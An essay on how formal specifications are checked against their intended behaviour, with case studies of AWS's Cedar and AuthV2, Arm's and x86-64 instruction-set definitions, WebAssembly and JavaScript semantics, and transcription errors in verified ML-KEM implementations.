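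AWS writes Cedar's main components both in Rust, as production code that has to be fast and give useful error messages, and in Lean, as a reference model that has to be easy to read. Shah's January 2024 poster, *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, shows the few lines of Lean in which the model's authoriser makes its decision. The authoriser collects the forbid policies that the request satisfies, then the permit policies, and answers "allow" only if it finds no forbid policies and at least one permit policy.

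### What the proofs cover

The team proved in Lean that the reference model denies every request that satisfies a forbid policy, regardless of the other policies and the application's data. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) lists six more properties, including that the model allows a request only if some permit policy applies and that the order of the policies doesn't affect its decision.

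The longest proof is about the validator, which checks policies against a description of the application's data before anyone uses them. The proof shows that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as a reference to an attribute that doesn't exist. When Cedar decides on a request, it ignores any policy that fails with an error, so an unvalidated forbid policy with a misspelled attribute would not block any requests.

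*How we built Cedar with automated reasoning and differential testing*, a 2023 Amazon Science post, shows how attempting a proof can expose a mistake. Its example is a faulty authoriser that denies a request if a forbid policy applies and otherwise allows it. This authoriser satisfies the rule that forbid overrides permit, but it would let Bob edit Alice's draft. The attempt to prove that every allowed request satisfies a permit policy fails.

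These properties do not fully specify the authoriser. An authoriser that denied every request would satisfy both the forbid rule and the rule that no request is allowed without a permit policy. The reference model completes the specification because it returns one definite answer for every request.

The English summaries of such theorems need checking too. Shah writes in a poster that a request is allowed "if and only if" at least one permit policy applies. But Alice's request to edit her deleted draft satisfies a permit policy, and Cedar must deny it under the poster's other theorem. Disselkoen and colleagues make only the correct half of this claim, that at least one permit policy applies to every allowed request.

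Their paper gives these line counts:

| Component | Reference model | Proofs | Rust production code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authoriser | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | None |
| Parser | None | None | 4,114 |

Excluding the parser, the Rust code is about seven times as long as the reference model. AWS's post from the same spring gives 24,915 lines of Rust for the same components, but that count includes many test cases. According to the post, the validator proof took 18 person-days.

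The reference model was originally in Dafny. Cedar's *Port Cedar formalization to Lean* (2023), the proposal to switch, says that Dafny's automation suited the short proofs about the authoriser but not the long one about the validator. Shah adds that small changes to the program or minor updates to Dafny made proofs time out. AWS deprecated the Dafny version in March 2024.

The switch also made testing much faster. Shah measured 4 to 5 microseconds per test for the Lean version and more than 3,300 for the Dafny version. Disselkoen and colleagues report a median of 6 microseconds for Lean and 10 for Rust, and AWS reports averages of 5 and 7 in its post. The Lean reference model is slightly faster than the Rust production code, although nobody tried to optimise it for customers.

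### A night of testing

Each test needs a set of policies, some application data and a request. Generating the three independently at random produces mostly useless tests. For example, a random policy might check a document's owner when the random data contains no documents, or when the documents have no owner attribute. Both programs then report an error and agree, so the test covers only error handling.

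Cedar's main generator therefore works in order:

1. It invents a schema, which lists the types of user and object in an imaginary application and their attributes.
2. It fills in data that fits the schema.
3. It writes policies and requests that refer to that data.

The test program then passes each case to both the Rust code and the reference model and compares their answers.

Policies that fit the schema rarely cause errors, so the team wrote another generator whose conditions may contain type mistakes. The testing tool steers its inputs towards code it has not yet run, and the team hoped this would lead the looser generator to produce well-formed conditions as well. It didn't, so they kept both generators.

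They also found that running every line of code was not enough. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from the main generator were simply `true` or `false`. They added a generator that builds more varied expressions, which cut the share to 9.7%.

The number of tests is uncertain. Amazon Science's 2023 post says that the team ran differential tests for six hours a night, about 100 million in total. In the talk *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, AWS engineer Pant (2026) also gives about 100 million a night. Disselkoen and colleagues say only that six hours on four virtual processors produces millions of inputs for most of the properties they test. The figure of 100 million is plausible, but it is strange that it stayed the same after the reference model became several hundred times faster, so Pant may have been repeating the older number.

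When the two programs disagree, someone has to find out why and change at least one of them. AWS's post says that no version of Cedar is released unless its reference model, proofs and differential tests are up to date, and Pant says that none ships until the two programs agree. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) says that automated checks on each change force the team to keep the Lean specification current. With ordinary documentation, a new feature can make it wrong without anyone noticing. The team also saves a small set of generated inputs and reruns them during development, which has caught mistakes in new features before the nightly tests would have.

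AWS now does the same for a service that analyses Cedar policies, for example to find out whether two sets of policies allow the same requests. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that the service is written in Rust and that engineers test it daily against verified Lean versions of its analyses.

### Which side is wrong

Disselkoen and colleagues report 25 defects, 21 found by testing and four by proofs. Shah's poster attributes 25 defects to differential testing alone and four more to failed proofs. Since the first total of 25 already includes the four found by proofs, Shah may have counted those four twice.

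Only ten of the 21 came from comparing the Rust code with the reference model. The others came from checking properties of the Rust code directly, such as that Cedar can print a policy as text and read it back without changing it.

The paper attributes two of the ten mismatches to errors in the Rust code and one to an error in the reference model, which wrongly rejected `::`, a valid IP address. It describes the other seven only as differences between the two programs. For instance, the Rust code accepted IP addresses containing octal (base-8) numbers, and the reference model did not. Such a difference can affect security because some programs read 010.0.0.1 as 10.0.0.1 and others as 8.0.0.1.

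An early version of Cedar could report the length of a string, and the two programs computed it differently, though neither was clearly wrong. A French flag emoji, for example, is one symbol to a reader, two code points in Unicode and eight bytes in UTF-8. The team had to choose among these ways of counting, and eventually removed the feature because it would confuse users more than it helped them.

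The written design can also be ambiguous, and two programmers working from it separately can each follow it faithfully and still produce different programs. Torlak reports that when the team added dates and durations to Cedar, they had to resolve ambiguities in the approved proposal before they could formalise it.

Write R(x) for the reference model's answer to an input, P(x) for the production program's and I(x) for the intended one, if there is one. Then

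R(x) ≠ P(x) ⇒ R(x) ≠ I(x) or P(x) ≠ I(x)

A mismatch shows that at least one program is wrong but not which one. When R(x) = P(x), both programs may still be wrong in the same way. Shared errors are a real possibility at AWS, because the same team maintains both programs and works from the same proposals. If both had used Amazon Science's faulty authoriser, which allows whatever no policy forbids, a hundred million tests a night would have shown no difference.

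The proofs help with this kind of error because they check the reference model against general statements that people can judge on their own, such as "no access without a permit policy". But they only cover properties that somebody thought to state.

### Why this is not a proof about the Rust code

The theorem that forbid overrides permit covers every input, but only for the reference model. The evidence for the Rust code is that it agreed with the reference model on the inputs the generators produced. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine defects that their tests missed. One was an incorrect implementation of the `in` operator in the Rust code, which no generated input exposed. The policy protecting the Trash folder depends on this operator.

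Other defects were hard or impossible to find with the generators. The generators build only grammatically correct policies, so they could not reveal that the parser crashed on some malformed ones. The validator ran forever on certain inputs that random tests were very unlikely to hit. The team found this fault because Lean requires a proof that recursive functions terminate.

Descriptions of Cedar can blur the distinction between the verified model and the production program. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* says that the team used Dafny to prove that "the implementation satisfies a variety of security properties". "The implementation" here means the Dafny version, and the paper explains in the next lines that the production Rust code was tested against it.

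Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways to prove properties of the production code. One was to verify the Rust directly, but the available tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library and would have forced programmers to write in awkward styles. The other was to write everything in Lean and ship the C code that Lean generates, but that code would have been hard to debug, and Lean programmers are scarce. They instead chose to test the Rust against a verified Lean model. This seems sensible while Cedar is still gaining features, but more testing can only make undetected differences between the two programs less likely, not rule them out.

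### AuthV2 and a quadrillion requests

More than 200 of AWS's own services use a different authorisation engine, calling it over a billion times a second in total. By 2019 the engine was about a decade old, and its maintainers found it harder and harder to be sure that a change would not affect customers. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how they spent four years replacing this engine, AuthV1, with a verified one, AuthV2.

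The team wanted customers to notice no difference except speed, so they took the old engine's behaviour as what was intended. Public documentation gave general rules, such as that a deny overrides any allow, but it didn't settle every case. The team read the old Java code and documentation, wrote a specification in Dafny, and proved that a faster Dafny implementation meets it. They then translated the implementation into readable Java with a compiler they built for the purpose, so that the old engine's maintainers could review it without learning Dafny.

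Unlike Cedar, AuthV2 has a proof about the program from which AWS generates its production code. The proof relies on the new compiler and on 1,557 lines of assumptions about Java's libraries. It does not establish whether the specification describes the old engine correctly, and the team checked this by differential testing in two stages.

The team first tested the specification in the laboratory. Dafny couldn't yet produce Java code, so they spent about two months writing a temporary version of the specification in Scala, which works with Java. They ran the old engine's tests on it, then compared the two on generated inputs. As with Cedar, random inputs were little use, because a random request almost never matches a random policy, so both engines deny it. The team wrote generators that made matches likely and found 13 differences, correcting the specification each time.

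The next stage used real traffic. Throughout 2023, the old engine continued to decide customers' requests while AuthV2 computed its own answers to the same requests and reported any differences. The team started with 0.1% of requests and raised the share to 100% as differences became rarer.

Shadow testing exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or omissions in the specification. One arose because the developers had deliberately dropped milliseconds from dates and times, reasoning that policy changes can take seconds to spread through AWS's network anyway. Most reviewers would probably have accepted that reasoning. But the old engine kept milliseconds, so in production the two engines sometimes gave different answers. Suppose a policy allows access until half a second past noon, and a request arrives a quarter of a second after that. The old engine denies it, while an engine that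 ignores milliseconds treats the two times as equal and allows it. The other mismatches included rare cases of wildcard matching and of how the engines represented Unicode text.

The team put eight versions of AuthV2 through shadow testing. The last agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about twelve days of traffic at a billion requests a second. AWS switched to AuthV2 in early 2024, ran the old engine as the shadow for another month, found no differences, and turned it off. AuthV2 makes decisions about three times as fast as the old engine.

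Chakarov and colleagues say that their effort split evenly among three tasks: writing the specification, implementation and proofs; building the compiler; and testing and validation. So checking that they had specified and built the right thing took about as much work as specifying, programming and proving it. In this project, the intended behaviour was available for any input. A team that had to ask people what they wanted might well put more effort into validation, or settle for less of it.

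### When the old behaviour is a defect

Using a running program as the oracle means copying its mistakes into the specification. Suppose the old engine had wrongly ignored letter case, so that a policy for `photo-*.jpg` also matched `PHOTO-1.JPG`. If the developers had specified the correct behaviour, shadow testing would have reported a mismatch, and they would have changed the specification to match the old engine. Dafny would then have proved that the new engine also ignores case on every input.

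The team had one safeguard against this. They proved 52 lemmas about what they expected of the specification, including that a deny overrides any allow and that string matching handles upper and lower case correctly. In the example, the lemma about case would fail for a specification that accurately described the old engine, showing the team that the engine didn't do what they believed. Chakarov and colleagues say that a failed proof would have meant either that the specification was incorrect or that the old engine behaved unexpectedly, but they don't report finding any defect in the old engine this way. A defect that no lemma covered would have passed unnoticed into AuthV2.

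A team that finds such a defect may decide to keep it, because customers have written policies based on the behaviour they observed, and some of those policies may depend on the mistake. Correcting it could lock people out or let others in. If the requirement is that nothing changes for existing customers, reproducing the defect is correct, and the documentation has to change instead. Hardly anyone would say that customers wanted a security hole, but comparison with the old engine does not distinguish a security hole from a defect worth keeping.

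Once the new engine is in place, defects are easier to correct. The team can make a small, visible change to the specification and prove that the new code meets it. For new features, the team also proves that the changed specification is compatible with the old one. That proof isn't possible for a correction, which is meant to change existing behavior. The team could instead prove that the two specifications differ only on the affected inputs, so that reviewers would know exactly what they are agreeing to change.

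Real traffic also contains only what customers do now, however many requests are tested, and an attacker may send a request that no customer ever would. The laboratory tests with generated inputs cover some of the missing cases, but they reached only 72% of the branches measured in the code.

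## Arm's processor definition and other reference semantics

AuthV2's proof relies on assumptions about Java's libraries. Every proof about running code relies on similar assumptions, often in the form of a reference semantics, which defines how a machine or language behaves. For example, a verifier proving something about a program that adds two registers takes the effect of the ADD instruction from the semantics, not from a chip.

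Write M(p) for everything that real processors can do when they run a program p, and D(p) for everything the definition allows. The verifier establishes that every behaviour in D(p) is acceptable. This guarantees something about real processors only if

M(p) ⊆ D(p)

If a processor can do something outside D(p), a program can have a valid proof and still go wrong. CompCert's definition of the PowerPC processor had this kind of error because it omitted a limit on the size of a number. People also reuse these definitions, so a mistake about one instruction can undermine the proofs of a compiler, a kernel and an encryption library.

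Hardware designers use the same definition as the specification that their processor has to meet. If it is too weak, a faulty processor could satisfy it. Programmers face the opposite danger, because a definition that is too strong excludes things that real processors do. Loosening a definition therefore reduces the risk for programmers but increases it for designers.

### From pseudocode to a program

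Arm's reference manuals define how any Arm processor must behave. They describe each instruction in English and in pseudocode, which looks like a program but which Arm originally wrote for human readers. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project at Arm to make the pseudocode run.

The manuals cover two families of processor, the A-class, which runs full operating systems, and the M-class, microcontrollers for small devices. Together they fill more than 6,000 pages and contain over 50,000 lines of pseudocode. Reid's team wrote a parser, a type checker and an interpreter for the pseudocode. Nobody had defined the language, so they worked out its rules from examples and negotiated the unclear cases with Arm's architects, who decide how the company's processors should behave.

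Fixing the syntax and type errors changed about 12% of the lines. Reid later cited this figure as evidence that specifications contain bugs, which makes the errors sound more serious than they were. His 2016 paper says few of them would have confused a human reader.

The gaps were more serious. Some places had a comment where there should have been code, and writing the code often revealed corner cases. The cycle of fetching an instruction, executing it and moving on to the next was described only in English, in passages scattered through the manual. To write it as code, the team had to work out what happens when the fetch causes a fault or when an interrupt is waiting. They added 8,190 lines of supporting pseudocode in all.

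Arm generates its published manuals from the same files, and the team put their corrections in those files. By contrast, a definition that outsiders write by reading the manual can fall behind when the manual changes.

### Running Arm's own tests

Arm already had a conformance suite, a set of programs that check whether a processor follows the architecture. Each program prints "PASSED" or "FAILED". Arm wrote the suite to test chips and simulators, and Reid's team ran it on the definition. The suite's 64-bit A-class part has over 11,000 programs, which execute more than 2.5 billion instructions, and its M-class part has over 3,500.

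A slide from Arm (2018) lists the stages of progress. At first the definition did not parse. Then the simulated processor could not get out of reset, then could not execute its first instruction, and then could not execute its first hundred. Even after a lot of optimisation, the interpreter ran only about 5,000 A-class instructions a second, so 2.5 billion would take one machine nearly six days.

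The definition eventually passed every test of individual instructions and every system test for the M-class. It passed between 98% and 100% of the A-class system tests, depending on the area. These percentages leave out tests of debugging features and of several processors working together, which make up almost half of the suite.

A failed test doesn't show which description is wrong. In one failure, the English text and the pseudocode disagreed about a feature. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, but Arm's simulator followed the English, and somebody had changed the test to match the simulator. Three of the four descriptions then agreed, so a majority vote would have rejected the pseudocode. The architects said that the pseudocode was right, so Arm corrected the English, the test and the simulator.

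The work also exposed faults in the test suite. Many M-class tests relied on behaviour that the manual labels UNPREDICTABLE, meaning processors may differ. Nobody had noticed because the chips happened to behave as the tests expected. The team also measured which lines of the definition the tests reached. One branch in floating-point rounding never ran, because the tests included a calculation that gave +0.0 but none that gave −0.0.

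### Rules that the whole processor should obey

A conformance suite can contain the same misunderstanding as the definition it tests, and it doesn't exist yet when architects are designing a new feature. Reid (2017), in *Who guards the guards?*, therefore checked the M-class definition, which has more than 15,000 lines, against 59 short properties of the whole processor. He took them from the manual's English rules, recent defects and conversations with the architects. He wanted the architects to be able to review the whole list, and he wanted the properties to describe the processor differently from the definition, so that the two were less likely to share a mistake. He therefore found little use for the many English rules that only restated the pseudocode.

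An example concerns lockup, a state in which the processor stops executing instructions because a fault has occurred that it has no way to report. The manual lists four ways out of it: a cold reset, a warm reset, a switch to the debugging state, or an exception (an interrupt or fault) of higher priority. Reid's version is close to this:

```
property ExitFromLockup
  assume Fell(LockedUp);
  Called(TakeColdReset) or Called(TakeReset)
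    or Rose(Halted) or Called(ExceptionEntry);
```

`Fell` means a condition was true before a step and false after it, and `Rose` means the opposite. `Called` means the definition ran the named function during the step. The property therefore requires any step that ends lockup to include one of the four events. It leaves the priority of the exception to a separate rule. A tool translates the definition and the property into one very large formula, and the solver Z3 searches for a step that breaks the property.

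Reid first tried the method on a defect that the architects had recently found. When an exception interrupts a program, the processor saves the program's registers on one of two stacks and records which stack the program was using. In some circumstances the definition did not record this. Reid asked the architects not to explain the defect, only to say how they could tell that it had occurred. He then wrote a property requiring bit 2 of the LR register to match the earlier choice of stack after every exception.

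Z3 found a counterexample in which the processor fails to save the registers while it is already handling an exception of the highest priority, so it can't report the failure and goes into lockup. An engineer who connects a debugger to find out what went wrong needs the missing record. The architects confirmed that this could be a symptom of their defect. When Reid applied their correction, all the properties about entering an exception held.

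In total he found 12 defects in the formal definition, all of which Arm fixed, and nine problems in the English. Some defects were ordinary programming mistakes, such as an uninitialised variable and a check that came after the action it was supposed to guard. Some debugging features ignored the signal that should disable them. Another defect passed a variable meaning "secure" to a function that expected one meaning "not secure". The most serious defect affected processors built without Arm's security extensions. These should never make memory accesses marked as secure, but the definition sometimes let them. That configuration had been tested much less than the one with the extensions, so the defect is better evidence of gaps in the testing than of the limits of testing in general. None of the 12 had affected a real processor.

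The English rules needed as much interpretation as the code. According to one rule, entering lockup leaves a record of exceptions unchanged. This was true in the previous version of the architecture, but nobody had updated the rule. Another gave the program counter's new value as 0xEFFFFFFE, but Z3 found cases where it was 0xF0000002. The rule referred to the value that a debugger reads, which for historical reasons is four lower than the value a program reads.

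Reid's own properties were sometimes wrong too. He wrote that taking an exception always raises the processor's priority level, and Z3 found a counterexample in which a fault occurs during the return from an earlier exception. He changed the property and left the definition alone. As with Cedar's mismatches, someone who knows what was intended has to decide which description is wrong.

The checks were not a complete proof. Z3 proved 299 of the 315 checks, three failed, and 13 ran out of time. Seven of those 13 were invariants, which the other proofs assume. Reid also didn't write properties for single instructions, such as one requiring ADD to add, because he thought tests covered those well enough.

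### Booting an operating system

Researchers outside Arm wanted to use the definition in proof assistants. *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2019) presents definitions in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. The researchers derived the Arm definition, which has about 23,000 lines, from Arm's own files. Their definition of RISC-V, an open instruction set, has a few thousand lines.

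Linux boots on the simulated Arm processor, and both Linux and seL4 boot on the RISC-V one. An operating system switches between privilege levels, sets up virtual memory and handles interrupts, so a serious mistake in the definition of any of these would probably cause an early crash. But an operating system uses each feature in the way its programmers thought sensible, so a successful boot is little evidence that the definition is right in the corner cases, where Reid found most of his defects. Companies have since joined the work on the RISC-V definition. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) credits contributors from Microsoft, Bluespec and VRULL as well as universities.

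*A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level Instruction Set Architecture* (Dasgupta, Park and colleagues, 2019) defines most of the instructions that ordinary programs use on Intel and AMD processors, leaving out obsolete instructions, cryptography and concurrency. Dasgupta and colleagues ran 1,548 test programs from the GCC compiler's collection on the definition and on a real processor, and the results matched after every instruction. The programs used only 30% of the 3,155 instruction variants in the definition, so testing with ordinary programs can leave much of an instruction set unchecked.

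### Errors in Intel's manual

For this reason, Dasgupta and colleagues also tested instructions one at a time. They ran each on more than 7,000 inputs and compared the resulting registers, flags and memory with those of a real processor. When the results differed, they checked whether they had misread Intel's manual, which is about 3,000 pages long. Usually they had, but in some cases the manual was wrong.

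One such case is `vpsravd`, which shifts several numbers to the right, each by its own amount. In the 128-bit version, one register holds four 32-bit shift amounts. According to the manual, the result depends on only the lowest 100 bits of that register, which include just 4 bits of the fourth amount. Suppose the fourth number is 8 and its shift amount is 32. The processor shifts every bit out and returns 0. Someone who followed the manual would read the amount as 0 and expect the result to be 8.

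Intel acknowledged all the errors. The paper refers in one place to two bugs in the manual, while the slides for *A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level ISA* give "8+ instances". The larger figure is probably the number of affected instructions, since the same mistakes recur in several.

Other people's formal definitions had errors as well. Dasgupta and colleagues took about 60% of their rules from Strata, a system that works out what an instruction does by searching for a sequence of simpler instructions with the same results. Strata simplified "A plus 0" to "A", which is wrong for floating-point numbers when A is −0.0, because the sum is +0.0. Dasgupta and colleagues also used Z3 to compare their rules with those of Stoke, another tool, and found mistakes in 42 of Stoke's instruction variants, including 12 where Stoke had swapped the order of an addition and a subtraction.

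The whole definition took eight person-months, much of it spent on the 40% of the rules written by hand from the manual. A language model could probably draft such rules much faster, and using one here is relatively safe. If it copied the manual's mistake about `vpsravd`, or made one of its own, comparing the rules with the processor would probably expose the error in minutes. A developer who asks a model to specify a payroll system has no equivalent reference to check the specification against.

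A definition also has to keep working after its authors stop working on it. The public repository for the K Framework's *X86-64-semantics* has a note that the definition is no longer compatible with the current version of the tool it was written for. Newer projects still start from manuals. *Sockeye* (2025) extends manual-based proofs and bug-finding to the configuration of a whole hardware platform.

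### Languages, where there is no chip

A programming language's semantics is checked against a standard and several programs that implement it, since there is no hardware to serve as the oracle. WebAssembly, a compact code format that web browsers can run, has an unusually precise standard, written partly in mathematical notation. *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* presents a version of that standard in Isabelle. The attempt to prove that well-typed WebAssembly programs behave safely exposed several problems in the official text, and the standard's developers took account of them.

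The Isabelle definition was later used to test Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly. Wasmtime's developers test it by fuzzing and need an oracle to supply the correct results. The standard has an official interpreter for this purpose, but it slowed down badly on some programs. In 2022 the definition's author, posting as conrad-watt in *wasmtime / PR #3797 Agenda item 03-17*, proposed an interpreter whose core comes from the Isabelle definition.

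The proof for its successor, WasmRef-Isabelle, first shows that a simple interpreter follows the definition, then that a faster one follows the simple one. The simple interpreter stores memory as a list, so distant addresses are slow to reach, while the faster one uses arrays. According to Trela, who worked on WasmRef-Isabelle, the Wasmtime team adopted it as their oracle. In Trela's comparison, the official interpreter completed 1.9 million tests, the slowest in 48 seconds. WasmRef-Isabelle completed 2.7 million, each in under a second.

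The proof guarantees that the interpreter never gives an answer that the Isabelle definition forbids. It doesn't show that the Isabelle definition matches the official standard, so a disagreement with Wasmtime could still come from an error in Wasmtime, the Isabelle definition or the standard's text.

JavaScript's standard consists mostly of numbered steps in English. JEST, a tool by researchers at the South Korean university KAIST, extracts a definition from these steps, generates programs from it and adds checks for the results the standard requires. It runs the programs on several JavaScript engines. If one engine fails a check, the fault is probably in that engine. If most fail, the fault is more likely in the standard, because several teams are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. JEST found 27 defects in the 2020 edition of the standard and 44 in the four engines it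 tested. This voting rule is sensible, but it would have given the wrong answer in Arm's case, where the English, the test and the simulator were all wrong.

### What a chip cannot settle

Suppose a tester runs a program on a processor and observes a behaviour. If the definition doesn't permit that behaviour, the processor or the definition is wrong. If the definition does permit it, the tester learns that the behaviour occurs, but not whether the definition should permit the others it allows. This matters because processor manuals leave many results open so that designers can build processors in different ways.

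Of the 996 instruction names in x86-64, 32 leave some result undefined in certain cases. For example, `andn` combines two numbers bit by bit and may leave any value in the parity flag, a single bit that other instructions can test. Dasgupta and colleagues found that the existing tools Remill and Radare each choose a definite result: Remill sets the flag to 0, and Radare leaves it unchanged. Both choices are too strong. With Remill's rule, a verifier could prove that a program which tests the flag after `andn` always takes the same branch, when on some processors it would take the other one. Testing on a processor that does set the flag to 0 would not reveal the problem. Dasgupta and colleagues instead give the flag a special undefined value, which a proof must allow to be either 0 or 1.

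A language model drafting this rule could easily repeat Remill's choice because programmers have often written it down, and a test on the wrong chip would then confirm the choice.

Arm's UNPREDICTABLE label is far more permissive. The processor may do anything that a program could achieve at the same or a lower level of privilege without such instructions, as long as it doesn't hang. This makes useful tests very hard to write, and Reid reports that his team therefore went on wrongly assuming that an UNPREDICTABLE instruction does nothing if its condition is false. They discovered the mistake only when a model checker compared a new processor design with the definition and reported an apparent defect in the design. The architects had recently clarified that such an instruction is UNPREDICTABLE even when its condition is false.

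Some loose rules can't be violated in a single run. For example, after the processor enters lockup, one register becomes UNKNOWN, so it may hold any value, including its old one. Checking that the definition leaves the value open would require comparing two runs, which Reid's tool could not do.

Manufacturers can also differ where programmers expect them to agree. Intel and AMD give different descriptions of `SYSRET`, an instruction that operating systems use to return to an ordinary program. Reid cites a security flaw that this difference caused in Xen, software that runs several operating systems on one machine. The flaw let attackers gain extra privileges on Intel processors. A proof based on AMD's description would not have ruled it out, because Intel's processors behave in ways that AMD's description excludes.

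Questions about several processors sharing memory are harder still, because each may see the others' writes in a different order, and a rare order may not show up in any test. Reid's definition treats each step as a single event and leaves out these differences in order. *Relaxed exception semantics for Arm-A (extended version)* (2024) was written in consultation with Arm's chief architect, among others. The reason for consulting Arm is that its specification is "correct by definition", according to a slide from Arm (2016). On the next slide, Arm asks whether the specification matches the behaviour of every Arm processor.

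The architects have the authority to decide what the text means, but the design they intend can still be flawed. Reid's team traced how data moved through the M-class definition to check that ordinary code could never obtain secrets held by secure code. Some of the leaks they found came from mistakes in writing the design down, but others were in the design itself and allowed attacks that the architects had not considered.

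## ML-KEM: checking the formal version of a cryptographic standard

A cryptographic algorithm has no chip to compare its formal specification with, as a processor does, but it usually has a public standard. The standard gives anyone verifying cryptographic code an unusually precise requirement, because programs that implement it differently can't communicate. Somebody still has to translate the standard into a formal specification, and can make mistakes in doing so.

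NIST, the US standards institute, specifies ML-KEM in its *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), also known as FIPS 203. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that others can read. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break older methods. The first computer generates a private and a public key and sends the public one. The second uses the public key to produce a secret and a ciphertext, and sends back the ciphertext. The first then recovers the secret with its private key. *Roughly one in twelve*, by a developer who blogs as bshastry, lists Chrome, Android and Signal among ML-KEM's users.

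A verified implementation of ML-KEM is code with a proof that it returns the same results as a formal version of FIPS 203 for every permitted input. Three companies each wrote a formal version of the standard in a different proof assistant. Cryspen used F\* for its Rust library libcrux, Microsoft used Lean for SymCrypt, and Apple used Isabelle for corecrypto.

### One formula, copied wrongly

ML-KEM does arithmetic modulo q = 3,329 on polynomials, each a list of 256 numbers from 0 to 3,328. To encrypt 256 bits, the sender turns each bit into one of these numbers and adds other numbers, including small random noise, to hide it. The recipient removes everything that was added except some of the noise, then rounds the result to recover the bit.

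To shorten the ciphertext, the sender also rounds its numbers to d bits each, and the recipient expands them again. FIPS 203 defines the expansion as

Decompress_d(x) = round((q / 2^d) · x)

The same function turns message bits into numbers, with d = 1. Whole-number division in a program drops the remainder, so to round to the nearest number a programmer adds half the divisor first. The divisor here is 2^d, and half of it is 2^(d−1). This is the formula from libcrux's F\* specification, without its type annotations, followed by the correct one:

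```
(x * q + 1664) / pow2 d            -- libcrux
(x * q + pow2 (d - 1)) / pow2 d    -- FIPS 203
```

The number 1,664 is half of q (3,329), rounded down. It belongs in the opposite function, Compress, which divides by q. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) traces the mistake to the first version of the file, written 18 months earlier. Libcrux's Rust code had the right formula throughout.

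| d | x | FIPS 203 | libcrux's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Symbolic Software, a security consultancy, claims that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input. This is true for the smaller values of d that ML-KEM uses, but for d = 11 the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including the one in the last row.

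The first two rows show why the error matters. A recipient reads any number from 833 to 2,496 as a 1 and any other number as a 0. FIPS 203 puts the two bits near the middle of their ranges, so noise of several hundred does no harm. libcrux's specification puts them at the top of their ranges, with 0 at 832 and 1 at 2,496, so noise that adds 1 to either number makes the recipient read the wrong bit.

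An obvious sanity check, that compressing a decompressed number gives back the original, would have missed this because the wrong formula also passes it for every x and every d from 1 to 11. The fault shows only when noise is present or when somebody compares the results with the standard's.

### Other places to slip

The second error that Symbolic Software found is an omission. To multiply polynomials quickly, ML-KEM rewrites each one as 256 different numbers, using the number-theoretic transform (NTT), and later converts the product back. One part of the ciphertext is

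v = NTT⁻¹(t̂ᵀ ∘ ŷ) + e₂ + μ

where μ holds the message, e₂ is noise, and the expression in brackets is a product in the rewritten form. Libcrux's specification left out NTT⁻¹, so it added numbers in one form to numbers in the other. F\* didn't object because both forms had the same type. If they had had different types, F\* would have rejected the line.

A specification can also get the byte order wrong. To generate a random polynomial, ML-KEM takes random bytes three at a time and splits each group into two 12-bit numbers. For example, bytes with the values 1, 2 and 3 give 513 and 48. Someone who read the bits from the other end would get 16 and 515, which look equally plausible.

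ML-KEM then skips any 12-bit number that is 3,329 or larger. If a transcriber wrote "larger than 3,329" instead, the formal version would accept 3,329 itself and shift every later number in the polynomial by one place. Only one number in 4,096 is 3,329, but a key pair in ML-KEM-768, the middle of the standard's three sizes, needs nine such polynomials, so about half of all key pairs would be wrong.

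A short definition can also depend on conditions stated elsewhere. When Apple published its proofs in May 2026, it illustrated them with a C loop that adds two polynomials and this Isabelle counterpart:

```
poly_add xs ys = map2 (+) xs ys
```

The definition adds the lists element by element and is much easier to read than optimised code. But it adds machine words, which wrap round when they overflow, whereas the standard adds modulo 3,329. `map2` also stops at the end of the shorter list. Before accepting this line as polynomial addition, a reviewer has to find the theorems showing that the numbers stay small enough not to overflow and that the lists have equal lengths.

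### Checking a transcription

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026) describes a Lean specification that closely follows FIPS 203, the ML-KEM standard. It has the same nested loops and makes updates in the same order, so that reviewers can compare the two line by line and spot errors more easily. A cryptographic specification can't be shortened by leaving choices open, as seL4's developers did with theirs, because every implementation must produce the same bytes. Language models help draft the Lean, and people review it.

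The Lean specification is also executable, and Microsoft's team runs it on official test vectors, which are published inputs with their correct outputs. Either of libcrux's two errors would have shown up on practically the first vector, since both affect every encryption. Cryspen does run test vectors automatically, including the well-known Wycheproof collection, but it runs them on the Rust code, which was correct.

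Test vectors are bad at catching bugs that only rare events trigger. In *Add ML-DSA/Dilithium verify support*, a Linux kernel mailing list thread, a reviewer describes such a bug in leancrypto, a C library unrelated to the Lean prover. It affects ML-DSA (FIPS 204), the signature standard that accompanies ML-KEM. For each polynomial, the library needed 256 random numbers that were small enough to use, and it prepared enough correct random bytes for 290. About 99.9% of the numbers are small enough, so the bug appears only if more than 34 of the 290 are too large. The chance of that is roughly one in 10⁶⁰. No test would ever find this bug by luck, though for the same reason it would never harm a user.

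More common faults can still be too rare for tests to catch. Apple found a missing step in an early version of its ML-DSA code by proving the code equivalent to the specification. In rare cases, the omission could have silently produced wrong results. Apple believes conventional testing would not have caught it.

Another check is to prove that the specified algorithms have the properties cryptographers want. Researchers have used the proof assistant EasyCrypt to prove that decryption recovers the message except with a tiny probability, when the noise grows too large. They have also proved that ML-KEM is secure under standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard. Microsoft proves a narrower property, that its formal version of the NTT performs the intended operation on polynomials.

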